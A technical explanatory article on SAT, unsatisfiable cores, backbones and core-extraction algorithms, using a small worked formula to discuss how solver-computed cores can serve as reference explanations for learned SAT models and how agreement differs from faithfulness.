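# Unsatisfiable cores and backbones as reference explanations for learned SAT models

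## What is a SAT decision, and what would explain it?

The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether a list of logical constraints on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. A literal is a variable or its negation (a, or ¬a for "not a"). A clause is an "or" of literals, and a formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, a form called conjunctive normal form. An assignment gives every variable a truth value, and a satisfying assignment makes every clause true. A formula is SAT if it has at least one satisfying assignment. Otherwise it is UNSAT. Engineers translate questions about chips, software and schedules into formulas and run SAT solvers on them. The best solvers can handle millions of variables, as Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*.

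Researchers have also trained neural networks on SAT problems and given such problems to language models. When a network outputs "UNSAT", the answer may come from logical inference or from a surface feature of the formula that correlates with unsatisfiability. SAT is unusually well suited to studying the difference because a solver can compute a correct reason for the answer. For an UNSAT formula, that reason is a core, a subset of the clauses that is UNSAT on its own. For a SAT formula, one candidate is the backbone, the set of literals that are true in every satisfying assignment.

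A small formula, F, serves as the example throughout:

| Clause | Literals | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c1 | (a) | a is true |
| c2 | (¬a ∨ b) | if a, then b |
| c3 | (¬b) | b is false |
| c4 | (¬a ∨ c) | if a, then c |
| c5 | (¬c ∨ d) | if c, then d |
| c6 | (¬d) | d is false |
| c7 | (e ∨ f) | at least one of e and f is true |

F is UNSAT because clause c1 makes a true, c2 then makes b true, and c3 forbids that. Removing c1 leaves six clauses, which make up the formula G. G is SAT, since setting a, b, c and d to false and e to true satisfies it. Three of the 64 possible assignments to the six variables satisfy G.

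### How solvers reason

The argument just given for F is an instance of unit propagation. A unit clause, which has a single literal, forces that literal to be true. The solver then deletes every clause that the literal satisfies and removes its negation from the others, which may leave new unit clauses. It repeats this until no unit clause remains or some clause has lost all its literals, which is a conflict. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) illustrates the rule with three clauses of exactly the same form as c1, c2 and c3. On G, unit propagation makes b and d false, then a and c, and stops at (e ∨ f), where the solver has to guess.

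The underlying rule of inference is resolution, which derives (w ∨ u) from (v ∨ w) and (¬v ∨ u), since v cannot be both true and false. In F, resolving c1 with c2 yields (b), and resolving (b) with c3 yields the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. A derivation that ends in the empty clause is called a refutation and proves the formula UNSAT, so these two steps are a refutation of F.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a variable's value, applies unit propagation, and, when it hits a conflict, uses resolution to derive a new clause that rules out the bad guess. Suppose a solver working on G guessed that a is true (a real one would propagate c3 first and never make this guess). Clause c2 would force b, violating c3. Resolving c3 with c2 gives (¬a), which the solver adds to its clauses. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential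 of Clause Learning* (2011) proves that resolution can always derive the learned clause from clauses the solver already has. So a CDCL run that ends in UNSAT produces a resolution refutation, and, as Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, the run cannot be shorter than the shortest refutation.

### The two answers need very different evidence

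Anyone can check that G is SAT by going through its clauses once and confirming that the assignment above satisfies each one. This takes time proportional to the length of the formula. A satisfying assignment is therefore a certificate, meaning an object that lets someone check an answer without trusting whoever produced it.

UNSAT is a claim about every assignment, and its proof can be enormous. The standard example is the pigeonhole formula, which states that n+1 pigeons fit into n holes with at most one in each. Haken proved in the 1980s that every resolution refutation of this formula is exponentially long. *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs* (2013) lists later, even stronger bounds for other families of formulas. Not all hard cases are contrived. According to Mull and colleagues, random UNSAT formulas whose number of clauses per variable falls within a certain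 range almost always have only exponentially long refutations.

These bounds hold for resolution, and stronger rules can allow much shorter proofs. Cook gave pigeonhole proofs of about n⁴ clauses by introducing new variables. Grosof and colleagues reduced this to roughly 2.5n³ in DRAT, the usual format for solver proofs today. But no proof system is known to have short proofs for every UNSAT formula.

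A problem from number theory shows how much larger a proof of unsatisfiability can be than a satisfying assignment. The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c², and one bit per number is enough to record the split, which takes less than a kilobyte. No such split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved this with a DRAT proof of almost 200 terabytes, from which they extracted a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes. Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, later produced a proof of two petabytes for a related problem. A formally verified checker confirmed it in about 36 CPU years, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019). Machines can check proofs of this size, but they are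 too long for a person to read to find out why no solution exists.

### What a learned model takes in and gives out

Most learned SAT models are graph neural networks (GNNs), which work on nodes joined by edges. The graph of a formula has one node for each literal and one for each clause. One kind of edge joins each literal to the clauses that contain it, and another joins each literal to its negation. F becomes 12 literal nodes and 7 clause nodes, with 11 edges between literals and clauses and 6 negation edges. The nodes carry no names, but Peltonen and Wattenhofer point out that the graph still determines the formula up to renaming, and that some information would be lost without the negation edges.

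NeuroSAT, the model that Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, is the ancestor of much of this work. Every literal node starts with the same vector of 128 numbers, and every clause node starts with another. The network then passes messages along the edges in rounds. In each round every clause adds up messages from its literals and updates its vector. After that, every literal adds up messages from its clauses, takes in the vector of its negation, and updates its own. Write L for the literal vectors, C for the clause vectors, and M for the table that has a 1 wherever a literal occurs in a clause. One round is then

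C ← C_u(Mᵀ L_msg(L))

L ← L_u(Flip(L), M C_msg(C))

L_msg and C_msg are small networks that compute the messages, and Flip swaps each literal's vector with that of its negation. C_u and L_u are LSTMs, recurrent networks that also keep a memory from round to round, which the formulas omit. After the last round (the 26th, in training), another small network turns each literal's vector into one number, its vote. The model predicts SAT or UNSAT from the average vote.

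In the first round on F, a receives a message from c1, and ¬b receives one from c3. In the second round, this information crosses the negation edges to ¬a and b. Both pieces reach c2 early in the third round, so three rounds are enough, in principle, for the vector of c2 to reflect the whole conflict between c1, c2 and c3. Whether a trained network uses this information is an empirical question.

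A message-passing network can't distinguish some satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. Peltonen and Wattenhofer give an example with three variables. One formula requires x1 = x3, x1 ≠ x2 and x2 ≠ x3, and is SAT. The other replaces the last condition with x2 = x3, and is UNSAT. Written as clauses, both formulas have every literal in exactly two clauses and two literals in every clause, so at each round the nodes of one graph receive the same messages as the nodes of the other. The network must therefore give both formulas the same answer. If it answers UNSAT, it is right about the second formula, but its answer doesn't depend on the contradiction.

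In *G4SATBench*, a benchmark of GNNs for SAT, Li, Guo and Si (2023) also tested a variant of the graph with one node per variable and two kinds of edge, for plain and negated occurrences. They found that the choice of graph made little difference to accuracy. *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026) instead uses a hypergraph, in which a single edge can join more than two nodes.

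A language model receives the formula as text, either as a list of clauses or as a puzzle in words. Its input therefore includes the order of the clauses and the names of the variables, although neither affects the answer. A graph omits both, which may matter a good deal. Selsam and colleagues trained an LSTM on an encoding of the clauses and could not get it above 50% accuracy, even on the training problems.

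A model's output depends on its training. NeuroSAT outputs a single bit, which gives a reader nothing to check. Other models output an assignment, which anyone can test against the clauses, or a score for each variable. To compute such a score, Li and colleagues join the vectors of a variable's two literals and feed them to a small network, which estimates the probability that the variable occurs in a core that a solver has extracted. If the solver extracted c1, c2 and c3 from F, the correct labels are 1 for a and b and 0 for the other variables. A language model can also write out an argument, such as "a holds by c1, so b holds by c2, but c3 rules b out." This may be a proof, but there is no guarantee that the model reached its answer this way.

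### Why researchers want a known explanation

Suppose a method for explaining neural networks highlights part of a molecule as the reason a network classified the molecule as toxic. Usually there is no known correct explanation to check this against. For this reason, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which compared ten explanation methods, used only synthetic data.

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known synthetic tests in *GNNExplainer*. They took a random graph of 300 nodes, attached 80 five-node "houses", and added some random edges as noise. The network had to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as not part of one. Since the house determines the label, they treated its edges as the correct explanation. An explanation method scores each edge by importance, and it does well if the house's edges score high. Their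 method, which searches for a small subgraph that preserves the network's prediction, beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average. On a harder dataset, with 3-by-3 grids attached to a tree, the margin was 43.0%.

But the planted shape need not be what the network uses. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of node, the square or the triangle inside the house predicts the label nearly as well as the whole house. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) relays the worse problem that a network that has to tell shape A from shape B can output "A" by default and detect only B. An explanation method that then fails to find A is not wrong, because the network did not use A. A SAT classifier can similarly output "UNSAT" unless it finds a satisfying assignment, and Selsam and colleagues suspect that NeuroSAT does roughly this.

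SAT removes part of this difficulty. A solver can verify that a given set of clauses forces the answer UNSAT, so nobody has to plant a motif or argue that the house is the real reason and the triangle isn't. But this shows only what follows from the formula, not what the network did.

### Agreement and faithfulness

Because of that gap, two measures need separate names. Agreement is how closely a model's explanation matches the reference explanation, the solver-computed structure that researchers treat as correct. Faithfulness is whether the explanation describes what produced the model's output.

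An explanation can easily have agreement without faithfulness, or the reverse. F has three unit clauses (c1, c3 and c6) and G has two, so a classifier that answers "UNSAT" whenever it counts three or more unit clauses is right about both formulas. Suppose a second program, trained separately to print cores, prints c1, c2 and c3 for F. That explanation agrees perfectly with the core but is not at all faithful to the classifier. The faithful explanation would be "there were three unit clauses", and it would score badly against any core.

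Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the usual statement of the problem for language processing. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and argue that tests of faithfulness should not use gold labels supplied by humans. Such labels reflect what the model should have done, and a good method should explain wrong answers as well as right ones. A core comes from a solver rather than from human judgment, but most of the objection still applies. If a network wrongly answers "UNSAT" on G, something caused that answer, but G is satisfiable and so has no core to compare that cause with.

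Agreement is easy to compute once the reference is fixed, but faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can read a network's reasoning directly. A thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, with researchers relying on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns against confusing this sense of faithfulness with another, in which a summary is "faithful" to the text it summarises, regardless of how the model produced it.

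### Why cores, and why backbones

For UNSAT answers, a core is the obvious reference. Clauses c1, c2 and c3 are enough to make F UNSAT, whatever c4 to c7 are. They form a minimal core, because removing any one of them leaves two that don't conflict. Cores also fit the way solvers work, since the original clauses used in a refutation always form one. A core is not yet a proof, because someone still has to show that its clauses conflict, which takes two steps here and may take astronomically many for a large core.

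SAT answers are harder to explain. A satisfying assignment is enough to certify the answer, but as an explanation it includes arbitrary choices. One satisfying assignment for G makes e true and f false, and another does the reverse, so G forces neither choice. The backbone of G contains only the literals that G forces, which are ¬a, ¬b, ¬c and ¬d. We might expect a model that reasons its way to a solution to settle those four first. But the backbone is not a certificate, because knowing which values are forced doesn't prove that the remaining clauses can be satisfied. It can also be empty, even when the formula is SAT. For example, the formula that consists of c7 alone is SAT, but none of its literals is true in every satisfying assignment.

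## What is a minimal unsatisfiable core, and why can there be many?

Besides {c1, c2, c3}, F has another core, {c1, c4, c5, c6}. Clause c1 makes a true, c4 then makes c true, c5 makes d true, and c6 forbids that. Neither core contains the other, so anyone who treats "the core" as the correct explanation of an UNSAT answer has to say which core they mean.

### Four definitions

For an UNSAT formula:

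- A core is any subset of the clauses that is UNSAT.
- A minimal core is a core that becomes SAT when any one of its clauses is removed.
- A smallest core is a core with the fewest clauses of all.
- A correction set is a set of clauses whose removal makes the formula SAT, although removing only some of them would not.

Most papers call a minimal core an MUS (minimal unsatisfiable subset) and a correction set an MCS (minimal correction subset). *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025), for example, defines core, MUS and MCS separately.

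A minimal core contains no smaller core. Removing clauses from a SAT set never makes it UNSAT, so if removing any single clause from a core leaves a SAT set, all the smaller subsets are SAT too. Dellert (2013), in *Interactive Extraction of Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores Enhanced By Meta Learning*, points out that this makes minimality much easier to check. For example, M1 = {c1, c2, c3} is a minimal core. The core M2 = {c1, c4, c5, c6} is also minimal, since any three of its four clauses can be satisfied together.

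F has no other minimal cores, because every core of F contains all of M1 or all of M2. Any set of clauses from F that lacks at least one clause of M1 and at least one of M2 can be satisfied. If it lacks c1, the satisfying assignment for G satisfies it. Otherwise, we set a and e to true. We set b to false if c2 is missing, or to true if c3 is missing. We set c and d to false if c4 is missing, c to true and d to false if c5 is missing, or both to true if c6 is missing.

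F has 128 subsets of clauses. Of these, 16 contain M1, 8 contain M2 and 2 contain both, so F has 16 + 8 − 2 = 22 cores. Only M1 and M2 are minimal, and M1 is the smallest. M2 has one more clause than M1, but it is still minimal because deleting any of its clauses leaves a satisfiable set.

### Correction sets, and their duality with cores

A core shows why the constraints conflict, and a correction set is a set of clauses whose removal resolves the conflict. Removing c1 from F leaves G, which is SAT, so {c1} is a correction set. If c1 stays, a repair has to remove one clause from {c2, c3} and one from {c4, c5, c6} to break both M1 and M2. That gives six more correction sets: {c2, c4}, {c2, c5}, {c2, c6}, {c3, c4}, {c3, c5} and {c3, c6}.

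The minimal cores determine the correction sets, and the reverse also holds. Say that a set of clauses hits a collection of sets if it shares at least one clause with each of them. It is a minimal hitting set if none of its proper subsets does the same. The hitting-set duality, which *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) credits to Reiter and to Liffiton and Sakallah, then has two halves:

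1. The minimal cores are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the correction sets.
2. The correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cores.

Let S be any set of clauses from the formula. If S shares no clause with some correction set, then removing that correction set leaves all of S in place. The remaining clauses are SAT, so S is SAT. Conversely, suppose S is SAT. Removing every clause outside S makes the formula SAT. We then put back as many of the removed clauses as possible while keeping the formula SAT. The clauses still missing form a correction set, and S contains none of them. So S is a core exactly when it hits every correction set, and the minimal cores are therefore the minimal sets that hit every correction set.

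For the second half, suppose we remove a set R of clauses. If R shares no clause with some minimal core, that core remains and the formula stays UNSAT. Conversely, if the formula stays UNSAT, the remaining clauses contain a minimal core that shares no clause with R. So removing R makes the formula SAT exactly when R hits every minimal core, and again the minimal sets coincide.

On F, the minimal hitting sets of M1 and M2 are {c1}, which hits both, and the six pairs, so the second half gives the seven correction sets found above. In the other direction, a set that hits all seven must contain c1 and either both c2 and c3 or all of c4, c5 and c6. A set without c2 and c5, for example, would miss the pair {c2, c5}. The minimal sets that meet these conditions are M1 and M2.

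Programs that list all minimal cores use this duality, according to *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012).

### How many minimal cores can a formula have?

A slightly longer version of F can have a very large number of minimal cores. Suppose one unit clause makes x₀ true, another makes xₙ false, and each step from xᵢ₋₁ to xᵢ has two routes. One route goes through a variable yᵢ, with the clauses (¬xᵢ₋₁ ∨ yᵢ) and (¬yᵢ ∨ xᵢ), and the other goes through zᵢ in the same way. Each minimal core consists of the two unit clauses plus the two clauses from one route for each step. The formula has 4n + 2 clauses and 2ⁿ minimal cores. With 20 steps, it has 82 clauses and 1,048,576 minimal cores, all the same size.

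This formula has far fewer correction sets than minimal cores. Removing either unit clause repairs it, and so does breaking both routes of a single step, which can be done in four ways. With 20 steps, there are 2 + 4 × 20 = 82 correction sets. Other formulas have more correction sets than minimal cores. A formula made of n separate contradictions, (xᵢ) and (¬xᵢ), has n minimal cores but 2ⁿ correction sets, because a repair has to remove one of the two clauses from each contradiction.

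A formula with m clauses has at most "m choose m/2" minimal cores (rounding m/2 down). No minimal core contains another, and Sperner's theorem gives this limit for any collection of subsets where none contains another. For seven clauses, the limit is 35.

Formulas from practical applications can also have many minimal cores. Kullmann, Lynce and Marques-Silva (2006), in *Categorisation of clauses in conjunctive normal forms*, examined 38 formulas that encode consistency checks on the configuration data for Mercedes cars. Twelve had a single minimal core, but one formula with 4,068 clauses had 6,863,389 minimal cores and only 175 correction sets. All of that formula's minimal cores come from the same 90 or so clauses, and about 29 of these clauses occur in every core. The cores range in size from about 38 to about 66 clauses. They overlap heavily, but returning one of them is still an arbitrary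 choice among nearly seven million.

### Which clauses matter?

Kullmann and colleagues argue that when a formula has many minimal cores, it is hard to attach much meaning to choosing one. They classify individual clauses instead.

A clause is necessary if removing it alone makes the formula SAT. The necessary clauses form the intersection of all minimal cores, and every resolution refutation has to use them. In F, only c1 is necessary. The intersection is usually not an explanation by itself. For example, {c1} is SAT. The intersection is UNSAT only when the formula has exactly one minimal core. It can be empty, for example when a formula contains two contradictions with no clause in common.

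A clause is potentially necessary if it belongs to at least one minimal core. Such a clause becomes necessary once suitable other clauses are removed. For example, deleting c2 from F makes c4, c5 and c6 necessary. The potentially necessary clauses form the union of all minimal cores, which for F is c1 to c6. By duality, this is also the union of all correction sets, because a minimal hitting set contains only clauses that occur in at least one of the sets it has to hit.

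Some clauses belong to no minimal core but can still appear in a refutation. If we add the clause c8 = (a ∨ ¬b) to F, every core still needs c1, which implies c8, so no minimal core includes c8. But a refutation can use c8 by taking a detour. It derives (b) from c1 and c2, then (a) from (b) and c8, then (b) again, and then the contradiction with c3. Kullmann and colleagues call such clauses "only usable".

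Finally, no refutation can use c7, because it is the only clause that contains e, and setting e to true satisfies it. In general, a clause is unusable exactly when some partial assignment satisfies it and every other clause containing a variable that the assignment sets. Such an assignment is called an autarky.

| Category | Where the clause occurs | In F with c8 added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary | In every minimal core | c1 |
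| Potentially necessary, but not necessary | In some minimal cores | c2 to c6 |
| Only usable | In no minimal core, but in some refutation | c8 |
| Unusable | In no refutation | c7 |

The detour through c8 is pointless, but other clauses in the same category can make it much easier to prove that a formula is UNSAT. Examples are the clauses that define the new variables in Cook's short pigeonhole proofs. The formula is UNSAT without them and no minimal core contains them, but the proofs are short because of them.

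Kullmann and colleagues favour the union as the best candidate for a canonical core, since it covers every cause of the contradiction and involves no arbitrary choice. I would add a reservation on their behalf if they had not half made it themselves: 

the union is hard to compute, as they say, and it also runs separate arguments together. For F it is a list of six clauses that doesn't show that there are two independent conflicts. For the formula with two routes per step, it is the entire formula.

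### How hard are these questions?

| Question about an UNSAT formula | Answer for F | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this set of clauses a minimal core? | Yes for M1 and M2 | DP-complete |
| Is this clause in every minimal core? | Yes for c1 | NP-complete |
| Is there a core with at most k clauses? | Yes if k is 3 or more | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this clause in some minimal core? | Yes for c1 to c6 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

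NP is the class of questions, including SAT, whose "yes" answers have certificates that are short and quick to check. A question is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Whether a clause is in every minimal core is a SAT question, because the clause is in every minimal core exactly when the formula without it is satisfiable.

Papadimitriou and Wolfe proved in 1988 that recognising a minimal core is DP-complete. A DP question combines a claim of satisfiability with a claim of unsatisfiability, and both must be true. Confirming that M1 is a minimal core means showing that it is UNSAT and that removing any one of c1, c2 or c3 makes it SAT. Three satisfying assignments, one for each removal, prove the SAT claims, but the UNSAT claim may need a very long proof when the core is large.

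As far as anyone knows, the other two questions are even harder. A core with at most k clauses exists exactly when we can choose at most k clauses such that every assignment violates at least one of them. Checking any such choice means solving an UNSAT problem. Questions of the form "is there a choice such that for all assignments..." make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. Even a solver that answered every SAT question instantly would still have to search through the possible choices.

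A clause belongs to some minimal core exactly when the formula contains a SAT set of clauses that becomes UNSAT when the clause is added. For c5, {c1, c4, c6} is such a set.

*Redundancy in Logic I* (Liberatore, 2002) classifies these problems for both SAT and UNSAT formulas by studying subsets that are equivalent to the whole formula and contain nothing redundant. When the formula is UNSAT, these subsets are its minimal cores. *On Computing the Union of MUSes* (Mencía, Kullmann and colleagues, 2019) confirms that the last question in the table is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for minimal cores specifically, and that finding a smallest core is at least as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

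In practice, finding a minimal core takes much less computation than finding a smallest one. Dellert explains that a program can find a minimal core with a number of solver calls that grows only linearly with the number of clauses. He also doubts that a smallest core is worth the extra effort, because it often adds little information.

The union also takes a long time to compute. Mencía and colleagues tried to compute it for 427 formulas, with a limit of 15 minutes each. A program that lists correction sets finished on 98 of them and their own method finished on 41, although it had found more of the union on average when time ran out (2,422 clauses against 2,090). Labeling every clause by whether it belongs to some minimal core is therefore probably feasible only for small or easy formulas.

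### Core variables and groups of clauses

Some learned models predict core variables rather than clauses. Core variables are the variables that occur in the core a tool has extracted. They are a and b for M1 but a, c and d for M2, so these labels also depend on which minimal core the tool extracts.

Labelling a core's variables also gives less information than labelling its clauses. In F with c8 added, the clauses that contain only a and b are c1, c2, c3 and c8, so the labels for a and b don't show that c8 has no part in the conflict. *HardCore Generation* (2024), a paper on generating hard UNSAT formulas, calls it "unnatural" that the earlier model NeuroCore predicts variables, since cores consist of clauses. But it acknowledges that NeuroCore did so to help a solver choose which variable to guess next.

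In other settings, single clauses are too fine a unit. A circuit component such as an adder becomes many clauses, and an engineer looking for a wiring error wants to know which components conflict. For this purpose, Dellert describes a definition by Nadel that divides the formula into groups of clauses and a background that is always present. A group core is a set of groups that is UNSAT together with the background but becomes SAT when any one group is removed.

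The group cores depend on how the clauses are grouped. Let c1 and c7 be the background of F. If the groups are {c2, c3} and {c4, c5, c6}, each is a group core by itself, and the two conflicts remain visible. If the groups are {c2, c4} and {c3, c5, c6}, neither group alone conflicts with the background, so the only group core contains both.

### Loose definitions in machine-learning papers

Papers on learned SAT models often treat "core", "minimal core" and "smallest core" as the same thing. *HardCore Generation*, for example, defines a "Minimally Unsatisfiable Subset (MUS) or a Core" of an UNSAT formula U as "the smallest possible subset of clauses from U that is UNSAT". The paper also describes core detection as NP-complete, which would be a surprisingly low complexity for finding a smallest core.

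*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns formulas into story puzzles for language models and uses an UNSAT core to judge the models' written reasoning. The paper first defines a core as "a subset of clauses that are inherently unsatisfiable", which fits any core, and later as "a minimal subset of unsatisfiable clauses". Taken literally, the second definition is wrong, because the clauses of a core are normally satisfiable one by one and conflict only together. It presumably means a minimal core. The worked example can't show the difference between a core and a minimal core, because its four clauses form a minimal core and there is no other core to choose.

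Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SATformer*, define a core correctly but then describe minimal cores as "the UNSAT cores with the smallest size". They have reason to prefer small cores as training labels, because these vary less than cores in general. They found them by going through every subset of the clauses, which was feasible because their training formulas had at most ten variables. But this description excludes some cores that are minimal in the standard sense, including one in their own example. That formula has nine clauses, and they name C2 = (x₂), C5 = (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) and C6 = (¬x₁) as the minimal core. It also contains C8 = (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) and C9 = (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃). C6 makes x₁ false, C9 then makes x₃ false, C8 makes x₂ true, and C5 forbids that. All four clauses are needed for this conflict, so {C5, C6, C8, C9} is also a minimal core.

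Whether an explanation of F counts as correct depends on how a core is defined. A model that answers "c1, c4, c5 and c6" has named a minimal core and given a complete reason for the contradiction, but these clauses are not a core under the definition in *HardCore Generation*. Under the first definition in *SATBench*, a list of all seven clauses would be correct, even though c7 is irrelevant.

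## How do solvers extract a core?

In practice, the reference core is whichever core a program returned. Extraction usually has two stages. A solver first produces a core as a by-product of proving the formula UNSAT, and another program then removes clauses until the core is minimal. For F, details of either stage determine whether the result is M1 = {c1, c2, c3} or M2 = {c1, c4, c5, c6}.

### Getting a first core

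One method adds a new variable sᵢ, called a selector, for each clause cᵢ and replaces the clause with (¬sᵢ ∨ cᵢ), which has no effect unless sᵢ is true. The solver then searches for a satisfying assignment under the assumption that every selector is true.

On F, these assumptions turn (¬s1 ∨ a) into a unit clause, which forces a. Then (¬s2 ∨ ¬a ∨ b) forces b, which violates (¬s3 ∨ ¬b). The solver works back from the violated clause, resolving it with the clauses that forced b and a, and gets (¬s1 ∨ ¬s2 ∨ ¬s3). This clause means s1, s2 and s3 cannot all be true, so c1, c2 and c3 form a core. If the solver had followed c4 and c5 first, the same procedure would have given M2.

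In a longer run, every learned clause includes the selectors of the clauses it was derived from, so the final conflict still identifies all the clauses the solver used. To test the formula without some clause, the program stops assuming that clause's selector, and the solver can keep everything it has learned. But selectors slow the solver down. *WhyUnsat* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell, 2026), a paper on an extraction tool of the same name, measured this on 20 timetabling formulas. The solver CaDiCaL took 43 seconds on average without selectors and 225 seconds with them, even though each high-level constraint had only one selector.

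The other method uses a proof, which the solver produces by writing each clause it learns to a file, in order, ending with the empty clause. This takes less than 2% of the running time on average, according to Nieuwenhuis and colleagues. A checker can verify most learned clauses without a record of how the solver derived them. It sets the clause's literals to false, applies unit propagation to the original clauses and the earlier learned ones, and checks for a conflict. The DRAT format also allows steps that need a more general check, such as introducing the new variables in Cook's pigeonhole proofs.

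To extract a core, the checker goes through the proof backwards. It first verifies the empty clause and marks every clause that contributed to the conflict. It then goes through the earlier learned clauses, from last to first. If a clause is marked, the checker verifies it and marks the clauses used in that verification. If not, the checker skips it, because no later verification used it. When the checker reaches the start of the proof, the marked original clauses form a core.

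Goldberg and Novikov proposed backward checking in 2003, but it was slow on proofs from modern solvers. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler (2013), in *Trimming while Checking Clausal Proofs*, made it practical, partly by having the solver also record which learned clauses it deletes. They tested it on industrial formulas from a 2009 solver competition. PicoSAT, which records in memory how each learned clause was derived, solved 81 UNSAT formulas within 900 seconds each. Glucose, writing a proof to disk, solved 123, and the checker verified all 123 proofs within the same limit. When Heule and colleagues changed PicoSAT to write out a proof, their checker found cores with 11% fewer clauses on average than PicoSAT's own. Their later tool, *DRAT-trim*, can save the marked clauses as a new formula, which is a common starting point for finding a minimal core.

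### Why the first core may not be minimal

A refutation can use a clause that belongs to no minimal core, as the detour through c8 showed. A five-clause formula, H, shows how a solver comes to do this. It comes, with other variable names, from Belov and Marques-Silva (2011), in *Accelerating MUS Extraction with Recursive Model Rotation*:

| Clause | Literals |
| --- | --- |
| h1 | (¬p ∨ ¬q) |
| h2 | (p ∨ ¬q) |
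| h3 | (q ∨ ¬r) |
| h4 | (q ∨ r) |
| h5 | (p ∨ q) |

Clauses h1 and h2 force q to be false, and h3 and h4 force it to be true. These four clauses are the only minimal core of H. Suppose the solver first guesses that p is false. Clause h2 then makes q false, which violates h5, so the solver learns (p). With p true, h1 makes q false and h3 makes r false, which violates h4. The proof is (p) followed by the empty clause. The checker works backwards through the proof. It marks (p), h1, h3 and h4 when it verifies the empty clause, and h2 and h5 when it verifies (p). The core therefore has all five clauses, including the unnecessary h5. Selectors would give the same core, because the solver would have learned (p ∨ ¬s2 ∨ ¬s5).

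Heule and colleagues reduce the problem by making the checker use marked clauses before unmarked ones. To verify (p), the checker assumes that p is false, at which point h2 and h5 are both unit clauses. If it uses h2 first, q becomes false and the marked clauses h3 and h4 conflict, so it never needs h5. But if it uses h5 first, the core still has five clauses.

A program can also run the solver again on the core, trim the new proof, and repeat until the core stops shrinking. Even then the core may not be minimal. For example, a solver that starts with the same guess on H will use all five clauses every time. Repeated trimming takes a lot of computation on large formulas, so programs often stop after a fixed number of rounds or when a round removes too few clauses. Researchers have used trimmed cores as training labels, which can therefore contain clauses like h5.

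### Deleting clauses one at a time

Deletion is the simplest way to make a core minimal. The program takes out one clause and calls the solver on the rest. If the rest is UNSAT, the clause stays out. If the rest is SAT, the program puts the clause back and never tests it again. Here are two runs on F, one from c1 to c7 and one in the opposite order:

| Call | From c1 to c7 | From c7 to c1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
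| 1 | c1: SAT, keep | c7: UNSAT, delete |
| 2 | c2: UNSAT, delete | c6: UNSAT, delete |
| 3 | c3: UNSAT, delete | c5: UNSAT, delete |
| 4 | c4: SAT, keep | c4: UNSAT, delete |
| 5 | c5: SAT, keep | c3: SAT, keep |
| 6 | c6: SAT, keep | c2: SAT, keep |
| 7 | c7: UNSAT, delete | c1: SAT, keep |
| Result | M2 | M1 |

Both runs make seven solver calls, one per clause, and both results are minimal. A single pass is enough because a clause that can't be deleted when it is tested stays necessary. If the other remaining clauses were satisfiable without it, they are still satisfiable after further deletions.

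The two runs differ because the first one deletes c2, which destroys M1, before it reaches any clause of M2 that it could delete. The result depends on which of the clauses c2 to c6 the program tests first. If it tests c2 or c3 first, it returns M2, and otherwise it returns M1. A random order would therefore return M1 three times in five and M2 twice in five. Theclauses of a formula are probably numbered without regard to its cores.

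### Insertion and QuickXplain

Insertion works in the other direction, starting with no clauses and adding them one by one until the set becomes UNSAT. The last clause added must belong to every core of that set, so the program keeps it, discards the clauses it has not reached, and starts again from the clauses it has kept.

Insertion adds the clauses of F in order from c1 to c7, and the set becomes UNSAT at c3. The program keeps c3 and discards c4 to c7. It starts again with c3 and adds c1 and then c2. The set becomes UNSAT at c2, so the program keeps c2 too. A third round adds c1, and the result is M1. Deletion in the same order gave M2. In the reverse order, insertion gives M2 and deletion gave M1.

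For a formula with m clauses and a largest minimal core of k clauses, deletion needs m solver calls, while insertion can need about m × k. QuickXplain needs on the order of k log m, because it can discard many clauses at once. It splits the clauses into two halves and tests the first half. If the first half is UNSAT, it discards the second half. Otherwise, it finds which clauses of the second half it needs in addition to the whole first half, and then which clauses of the first half it needs in addition to those it kept from the second. It solves each of these smaller problems the same way.

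Suppose the first half of F is c1 to c4. It contains M1 and is UNSAT, so a single call eliminates c5, c6 and c7. The program then splits c1 to c4 into {c1, c2} and {c3, c4}. {c1, c2} is SAT, but {c1, c2, c3} is UNSAT, so the program drops c4 and keeps c3. Three more calls show that c3 is SAT alone and with either c1 or c2, so c1 and c2 are both necessary. The program returns M1 after six calls.

QuickXplain should have a large advantage when the minimal core is a tiny part of the formula. With a million clauses and a minimal core of ten, for example, k log m is about 200. But programs normally trim the formula first, and the minimal core is then most of what remains. In Belov and Marques-Silva's experiments, the minimal cores contained on average 93% of the trimmed formula's clauses. Splitting the clauses in half then helps little, because there are few to discard.

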